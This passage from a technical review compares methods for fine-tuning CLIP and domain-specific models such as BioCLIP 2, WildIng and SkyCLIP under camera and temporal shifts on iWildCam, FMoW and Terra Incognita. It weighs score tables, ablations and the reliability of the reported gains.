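The best OOD score on iWildCam is 2.5 points above plain fine-tuning, but the gap between ID and OOD scores is still 11.5 points. Only CAR-FT brings the gap below 10 points, and half of that reduction comes from a lower ID score. CAR-FT is also the only method in the table that scores lower than plain fine-tuning at familiar cameras and higher at new ones. This is what we would expect if preserving context made a model rely less on particular cameras, but the 1.4-point change in each direction could also be chance.

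SAE-FT's OOD score on iWildCam has a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs, so the standard error of its average is about $1.6/\sqrt{3} = 0.9$ points. Its 1.0-point lead over StarFT could easily be noise. Its 2.5-point lead over plain fine-tuning is more convincing, but the baseline also varies between runs. On FMoW the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, so the 2.6-point gain is more reliable. But the $L_2$ penalty achieves the same gain, so the dictionary seems to add nothing there.

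The rows also come from different experiments. The SAE-FT and $L_2$ penalty results are from the paper's own experiments, and the other five rows are from Kim and colleagues' work on StarFT. On iWildCam, FLYP scores 48.5 ID and 36.6 OOD in this table, but 52.2 ID and 35.6 OOD in Goyal and colleagues' paper. The 3.7-point difference in ID scores is larger than most differences between methods. Comparisons with papers that report accuracy instead of macro F1 on iWildCam are even less reliable.

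### Whether gains on ImageNet carry over

Researchers usually develop these methods with ImageNet in mind, where zero-shot CLIP is strong. The table below shows how much each method changes the OOD score relative to plain fine-tuning in the same comparison. The ImageNet column uses the average of four shifted sets.

| Method (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | +1.5 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
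| CAR-FT | +3.4 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| CaRot | +4.6 | −6.4 | −13.4 |
| StarFT | +5.3 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| $L_2$ penalty | +5.4 | −0.9 | +2.6 |
| SAE-FT | +5.5 | +2.5 | +2.6 |

Apart from CaRot, the methods that gain more on ImageNet also tend to gain more on FMoW, but the FMoW gains are less than half as large. This pattern is less consistent on iWildCam, where the $L_2$ penalty does worse than plain fine-tuning. A method that does well on ImageNet is therefore worth trying on these datasets, but the gain may not be of similar size.

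CaRot's failure suggests that a method can suit ImageNet and harm a model elsewhere, but the evidence is mixed because Li and colleagues got very different results with the same method and encoder.

| CaRot (ViT-B/16) | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Kim and colleagues | 40.6 | 29.2 | 51.9 | 26.8 |
| Reported by Li and colleagues | 49.7 | 34.3 | 68.8 | 39.8 |

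In the second set of results, CaRot is 0.7 points below plain fine-tuning on iWildCam and 0.6 above it on FMoW, so the method doesn't always fail on these datasets. Li and colleagues chose their settings by ID validation score, which would have ruled out a model with an ID accuracy of 51.9% on FMoW. The lower scores may come from settings that suited ImageNet, such as a running average that keeps too much of zero-shot CLIP for too long. Even with better settings, though, CaRot has almost no benefit on either dataset.

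### Results with the largest encoder

For ViT-L/14@336px, the published scores combine the new objectives with WiSE-FT.

| Method with averaging (ViT-L/14@336px) | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, $\alpha = 0.5$ (Wortsman and colleagues) | 55.8 | 46.1 | 73.0 | 49.5 |
| FLYP (Goyal and colleagues) | 59.9 | 46.0 | – | – |
| FLYP (Li and colleagues) | – | 47.1 | 72.6 | 50.7 |
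| AutoFT (Choi and colleagues) | 63.5 | 52.0 | 72.1 | 51.8 |
| DRM (Li and colleagues) | – | 51.8 | 73.8 | 53.1 |

FLYP's 46.0 was the highest OOD score on the iWildCam leaderboard when Goyal and colleagues reported it, but plain fine-tuning with averaging had already reached 46.1 in 2021. FLYP's advantage with this encoder is again mostly at cameras seen in training. Li and colleagues treat 47.1 as the best previous result, although Choi and colleagues had reported 52.0 some months earlier.

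AutoFT and DRM both score almost six points higher at new cameras than plain fine-tuning with averaging. AutoFT uses labelled photographs from other cameras and DRM uses written descriptions, so both add information missing from the training set. Choi and colleagues found AutoFT's loss weights using ViT-B/16 and reused them for the larger encoder, so an objective can transfer well between encoders on the same dataset even if it transfers poorly from FMoW to iWildCam.

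AutoFT's gap between ID and OOD scores is 11.5 points, compared with 9.7 for plain fine-tuning with averaging. Its effective robustness is 5.0 points, compared with 6.9, on the illustrative line with slope 1, and 8.3 compared with 8.6 with slope 0.8. AutoFT is the better choice for a new camera because its OOD score is higher, but by this measure that score is no higher than expected from a fine-tuned and averaged CLIP model with the same ID score.

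## Models pretrained or adapted for wildlife and satellite images

Nearly all the training objectives tested so far were applied to general-purpose CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web. Researchers can instead start from a model built for wildlife or satellite images. Some of these models score much higher than CLIP before fine-tuning, but there is little evidence that their performance drops less at new cameras or in later years. The studies below use datasets other than the WILDS versions of iWildCam and FMoW, so their scores can't be ranked against those in earlier sections.

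### From the Serengeti to the American Southwest

In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tested how models handle a change of region. They trained the models on 46 classes of African camera-trap photographs from Snapshot Serengeti and tested them on 16 classes from the southwestern United States in Terra Incognita. An automatic detector cropped the photographs around the animals, so the task includes few empty frames, which make up a third of iWildCam.

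Their model, WildIng, combines each photograph with a written description of it.

1. ChatGPT writes several short descriptions of each class, such as the white stripe on a badger's head. A text encoder turns them into vectors, and their average is the class vector $t_j$.
2. An image encoder turns photograph $i$ into a vector $v_i$.
3. LLaVA, a model that produces text about images, describes the animal in the photograph. The text encoder turns this description into a vector, and a small trainable network adjusts it to give $l_i$.
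4. The score for class $j$ is a weighted average of two similarities:

$$
S_{ij} = \alpha\,\cos(v_i, t_j) + (1-\alpha)\,\cos(l_i, t_j).
$$

Both encoders come from Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts. They stayed frozen in the test across regions, and only the small network was trained on the Serengeti photographs, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Santamaria and colleagues reason that a badger's stripe can be described the same way in any landscape, while the image vector also reflects vegetation and lighting.

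The WildIng paper compares its model with several others. The "adapter" models add a small trainable network to a frozen encoder. WildCLIP fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on camera-trap photographs with captions, and its LwF ("learning without forgetting") version is meant to preserve CLIP's earlier abilities. BioCLIP is a CLIP-type model trained on pictures of plants, animals and fungi with their taxonomic names. The table gives each model's accuracy. Terra Incognita has two test sets, cis and trans, and both are new to a model trained on images from Africa.

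| Model | Serengeti | Terra Incognita, cis | Terra Incognita, trans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | – | 39.1 | 34.7 |
| Long-CLIP, no further training | – | 42.4 | 37.6 |
| BioCLIP, no further training | – | 21.1 | 14.5 |
| CLIP Adapter | 84.8 | 27.5 | 16.2 |
| BioCLIP Adapter | 80.5 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| WildCLIP | 68.7 | 41.6 | 37.5 |
| WildCLIP-LwF | 69.5 | 43.7 | 40.2 |
| WildIng | 90.7 | 50.1 | 40.0 |

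Training the CLIP adapter on African photographs more than halved CLIP's accuracy on the trans set, whereas training on iWildCam greatly improves CLIP's accuracy at new cameras. The difference is likely because the African and American photographs show different animals. WILDS removes test photographs of species absent from training, but an adapter trained in the Serengeti has to classify American animals it has no labels for. The adapter's drop of 68.6 points therefore combines the effects of new landscapes, new species and a different number of classes, and isn't comparable with the 12-point gap of fine-tuned CLIP on iWildCam. The encoder was frozen, so damaged features can't explain the drop.

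WildIng has the best score on the cis set and matches WildCLIP-LwF on the trans set. Its 90.7% on the Serengeti comes from a separate version whose image encoder was also trained, so the table doesn't show the gap for any single WildIng model.

Santamaria and colleagues removed parts of WildIng to measure what each one adds, and found that much of the model's accuracy in the new region also comes from Long-CLIP.

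| Photograph represented by | Class vectors from | Trained on Serengeti | Cis | Trans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | camera-trap templates | no | 46.7 | 37.2 |
| Image | ChatGPT descriptions | no | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA description | ChatGPT descriptions | yes | 33.6 | 26.7 |
| Both | camera-trap templates | yes | 47.6 | 39.0 |
| Both | ChatGPT descriptions | yes | 50.1 | 40.0 |

On the trans set, the full model is only 0.9 points better than Long-CLIP with ChatGPT's class descriptions and no training, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.9 points between training runs. On the cis set, the full model is 3.4 points better than the best untrained version. The trained description branch is weak alone but helps when combined with the image, much as zero-shot CLIP can help a stronger fine-tuned model.

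The choice of language model matters far more than the training. With class descriptions from LLaMA, Qwen or Phi instead of ChatGPT, accuracy was below 30% on the cis set and below 23% on the trans set, worse than plain CLIP. Santamaria and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the descriptions. DRM was much less sensitive to the choice of language model on iWildCam, but it also trained the encoders on labelled photographs of the same species. WildIng therefore shows that good written descriptions can modestly raise accuracy in a new region, but it doesn't establish that they shrink the ID-OOD gap.

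### New cameras in the same region

A smaller experiment by Santamaria and colleagues is closer to iWildCam. They trained the models on 12,313 Terra Incognita photographs and tested them on the dataset's two test sets, cis (from the training cameras) and trans (from other cameras).

| Model | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training | 39.1 | 34.7 | 4.5 |
| CLIP linear probe | 78.1 | 67.2 | 10.9 |
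| CLIP Adapter | 79.5 | 69.1 | 10.4 |
| BioCLIP Adapter | 77.1 | 63.5 | 13.6 |
| WildCLIP | 91.7 | 84.5 | 7.2 |
| WildCLIP-LwF | 88.9 | 82.9 | 6.0 |
| WildIng | 84.1 | 75.8 | 8.3 |

The two adapter rows use the same encoder size and training method, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of domain pretraining. Starting from BioCLIP instead of CLIP gave lower accuracy on both sets and a gap 3.2 points wider. The wider gap could be due to chance, since the averages cover only three runs and the CLIP adapter's accuracy at new cameras has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. But there is no sign that BioCLIP's pretraining makes the gap smaller.

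WildCLIP does much better than the frozen encoders at new cameras and has a smaller gap. In this experiment it also started from general CLIP and learned only from Terra Incognita, so its advantage comes from how it was fine-tuned. Like the iWildCam results, this suggests that training the image encoder helps more than it hurts at new cameras. CLIP without fine-tuning also scores 4.5 points lower on photographs from new cameras, which suggests that these photographs are harder and that part of every gap in the table is unrelated to training.

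### Close-up photographs and camera-trap frames

BioCLIP's weak results may be due to its training images. Photographs taken to identify a species usually show the animal large and in focus, whereas a camera trap may capture only a back leg at night.

In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a successor to BioCLIP on 214 million images covering about 952,000 taxonomic groups. Most are photographs taken by the public or pictures of museum specimens, and about 618,000 (0.3%) come from camera traps. They tested several models on five camera-trap datasets and nine other tasks, including ones on birds, insects, fungi and plants.

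| Model | Encoder | Nine other tasks, zero-shot | Camera traps, zero-shot | Camera traps, 5 labels per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-L/14 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 53.9 |
| BioCLIP 2 | ViT-L/14 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-L/14 | – | – | 66.8 |
| BioCLIP | ViT-B/16 | 38.2 | 31.7 | 54.3 |
| BioTrove-CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 27.9 | 10.7 | 47.9 |

BioCLIP beats the larger CLIP model by only 2.2 points on camera traps, compared with 13.2 on the other tasks. BioTrove-CLIP, whose biological training images all come from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, is far behind CLIP on camera traps but slightly ahead on the other tasks. Learning to identify species in ordinary photographs evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can identify them as well in camera-trap frames.

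The comparison between CLIP and BioCLIP 2 is the most informative because BioCLIP 2 has the same encoder and started from that CLIP model's weights. The additional training raised zero-shot accuracy on camera traps by 24.4 points. Gu and colleagues credit the wider range of species and image types. Camera-trap images made up 0.3% of the training data, but their contribution is unknown because Gu and colleagues did not train a version without them.

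Some of BioCLIP 2's gain over CLIP may come from the species names in the prompts. The prompts for four of the five camera-trap datasets used scientific names, which are part of BioCLIP 2's training labels but are probably rare in web captions. BioCLIP 2 gained between 22 and 30 points over CLIP on those four, and 15.5 on the fifth, a collection from islands that uses common names. But the gain on the island photographs was also the smallest when the classifier used five labelled images per species instead of names, so these photographs may benefit less from this pretraining whichever names are used.

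The names used in prompts may also explain why BioCLIP does so badly on Terra Incognita. On the island dataset it scored 8.7 points below CLIP, while its small average advantage came from the datasets with scientific names. Whether a model looks better or worse than CLIP can therefore depend partly on how researchers write its prompts.

With five labels per species, BioCLIP 2's lead over CLIP falls to 13.8 points, and DINOv2 comes within a point of BioCLIP 2. DINOv2 learned from images without any species labels or captions, so biological pretraining isn't the only way to get useful features for camera traps. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (Vyskočil and Picek, 2024) also found DINOv2 competitive. Its pipeline, which combines DINOv2 with a similarity search, lost only 1.0% in accuracy on photographs from the American Southwest and 4.7% on a private dataset from Central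 Europe.

Gu and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates of the test images from their training data, so direct copying is an unlikely explanation for the higher scores. This check wouldn't remove different photographs from the same camera, if there were any. Their tests also don't compare scores on familiar and new cameras, and they leave out empty frames, which a detector had removed from BioCLIP 2's training data.

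### Fine-tuning a model that is already good

How much fine-tuning can gain or lose depends on how good the starting model is. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), Jeon, Tian and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2 at 546 cameras. At each camera, the model chose only among the species known to occur there, which is much easier than choosing among iWildCam's 182 labels. Zero-shot accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

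The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a camera's past photographs and tested it on photographs from the next period at the same camera. At 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot scores, fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. By the earlier formula for corrected and spoiled answers, at least about 30% of the answers that were correct before fine-tuning must have become wrong. This drop resembles CLIP's loss on the shifted ImageNet sets more than its gain on iWildCam, probably partly because the starting score was high.

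The training data are another problem. On average, the two most common species account for about 71% of the photographs at a camera, and the mix of species changes from one period to the next. The change over time is only part of the problem, because plain fine-tuning did worse than zero-shot BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras even when the training photographs came from all periods.

Combining LoRA with balanced softmax largely solved this. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, and balanced softmax adjusts the loss for how common each class is. With both changes, accuracy on future photographs at the 20 cameras rose to 82.2%. When the researchers trained on all periods, the number of cameras where fine-tuning did worse than zero-shot fell from 214 to 72.

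The balanced loss can test whether class counts explain FLYP's higher ID score on iWildCam because, apart from a constant, it has the same form as the image-to-text part of FLYP's loss with one template. In a trial at 20 cameras, the balanced loss alone improved on plain fine-tuning by less than a point, and so did LoRA alone. This is some evidence that class counts alone don't explain FLYP's gain, although the model and data differ from those in the FLYP experiments.

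Jeon and colleagues also averaged the weights of BioCLIP 2 and its adapted version, as WiSE-FT does. This helped at some cameras, but they chose the mixing coefficient by test accuracy, so the gains are an upper limit. They tested how a domain model holds up over time at one camera, but not how much worse it would do at a new one. Their results also suggest that preserving pretrained features could matter more for BioCLIP 2 on iWildCam than it does for CLIP.

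### CLIP models for satellite images

The web is a poor source of captioned satellite images. Wang, Prabha and colleagues (2023), in *SkyScript*, searched 2.3 billion web images and found only 726,000 overhead ones, or 0.03%. They instead built a dataset by matching overhead images with labels from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit. They turned a label such as "power pole" into a caption if the object should be visible at the image's resolution. They then kept the half of the pairs with the highest CLIP similarity scores, about 2.6 million, and continued CLIP's training on them to produce SkyCLIP.

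Zero-shot tests of the models covered seven satellite datasets, including 106,081 images from the original FMoW validation set. This set has the same 62 categories as the WILDS version but doesn't separate earlier from later years.

| Model | ViT-B/32, FMoW | ViT-B/32, seven datasets | ViT-L/14, FMoW | ViT-L/14, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 17.6 | 49.7 | 26.2 | 53.8 |
| RemoteCLIP | 11.1 | 49.1 | 16.8 | 50.0 |
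| CLIP trained further on overhead web images | 19.2 | 50.6 | 27.2 | 57.9 |
| SkyCLIP | 19.2 | 53.0 | 27.1 | 59.9 |

With the larger encoder, SkyCLIP gained 6.2 points on average but only 0.9 on FMoW. A version trained on fewer, better-matched pairs did slightly better on FMoW, at 28.0%. Since training on 2.6 million more images from above helped so little on FMoW, a shortage of such images is probably not the main reason CLIP scores low there.

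Labelled data made a much larger difference in the earlier WILDS experiments, where a linear probe trained on 3% of the FMoW labels beat zero-shot CLIP by 13 points. FMoW's categories describe what a building is for, and a model may need labelled examples to learn which visible details indicate its use.

RemoteCLIP does worse than CLIP on FMoW with both encoders. *RemoteCLIP* (2023) reports average gains of 2.9 to 6.4 points over CLIP on 12 satellite datasets, but also consistent losses on some of them. Wang and colleagues note that RemoteCLIP's training captions came from existing labelled datasets, which cover a limited range of categories. Training on satellite images can evidently make a model worse at a satellite task it wasn't designed for.

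If a model's pretraining captions came from FMoW's labels, the model would already have trained on the task, and this contamination could make its zero-shot score meaningless. Wang and colleagues state that SkyCLIP's additional training data included no FMoW images. SkyCLIP's images come from open collections and FMoW's from commercial satellites, so the two are unlikely to share images, although they could show the same places. Contamination is less of a concern for RemoteCLIP here, because it would normally raise a score, and RemoteCLIP's score is below CLIP's.

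Pretraining on unlabelled images could also compromise a test on the WILDS splits, because a model pretrained on the whole original FMoW collection would already have seen images from the years that WILDS holds out from training.

The zero-shot scores don't show whether satellite pretraining would reduce the loss in Africa after fine-tuning. SkyScript's high-resolution images come mainly from the United States and Europe, and OpenStreetMap is less complete in developing countries, so pretraining on SkyScript could raise the average score without helping the worst region. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues used a ResNet-50 also pretrained on satellite images, but a linear probe on it still scored 12.5 points lower on the other two continents in their test than on North America, so satellite pretraining did not remove the gap there.

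### A comparison under the WILDS splits

None of these studies fine-tunes a wildlife or satellite model on a WILDS training set and measures it on both the ID and OOD test sets. BioCLIP 2 and the CLIP model it started from would be a good pair to compare on iWildCam. Researchers could fine-tune both with the same settings, start each from its own linear probe so that differences in class names don't matter, and repeat the runs with several learning rates and random seeds. They would first need to check that BioCLIP 2's training data contain no photographs from the iWildCam test cameras.

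A higher OOD score alone would not show that domain pretraining helps with the shift. Suppose the model that started from BioCLIP 2 scored 60 ID and 47.6 OOD. Its gap would be 12.4 points, almost the same as that of the fine-tuned ViT-L/14@336px, and both models would have an effective robustness of 4.2 points on the illustrative line with slope 1. If it scored 52 OOD with the same ID score, the gap would shrink to 8 points and effective robustness would roughly double to 8.6.

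It would also help to continue CLIP's pretraining on the same number of unrelated web images, since BioCLIP 2 might benefit from the extra training as well as from the wildlife images. Gu and colleagues also trained versions on 1, 10 and 50 million biological images, and comparing these could show whether the gap changes with the amount of domain data. For FMoW, the same design would mean comparing SkyCLIP with the CLIP weights it started from and reporting accuracy for each region in both periods.
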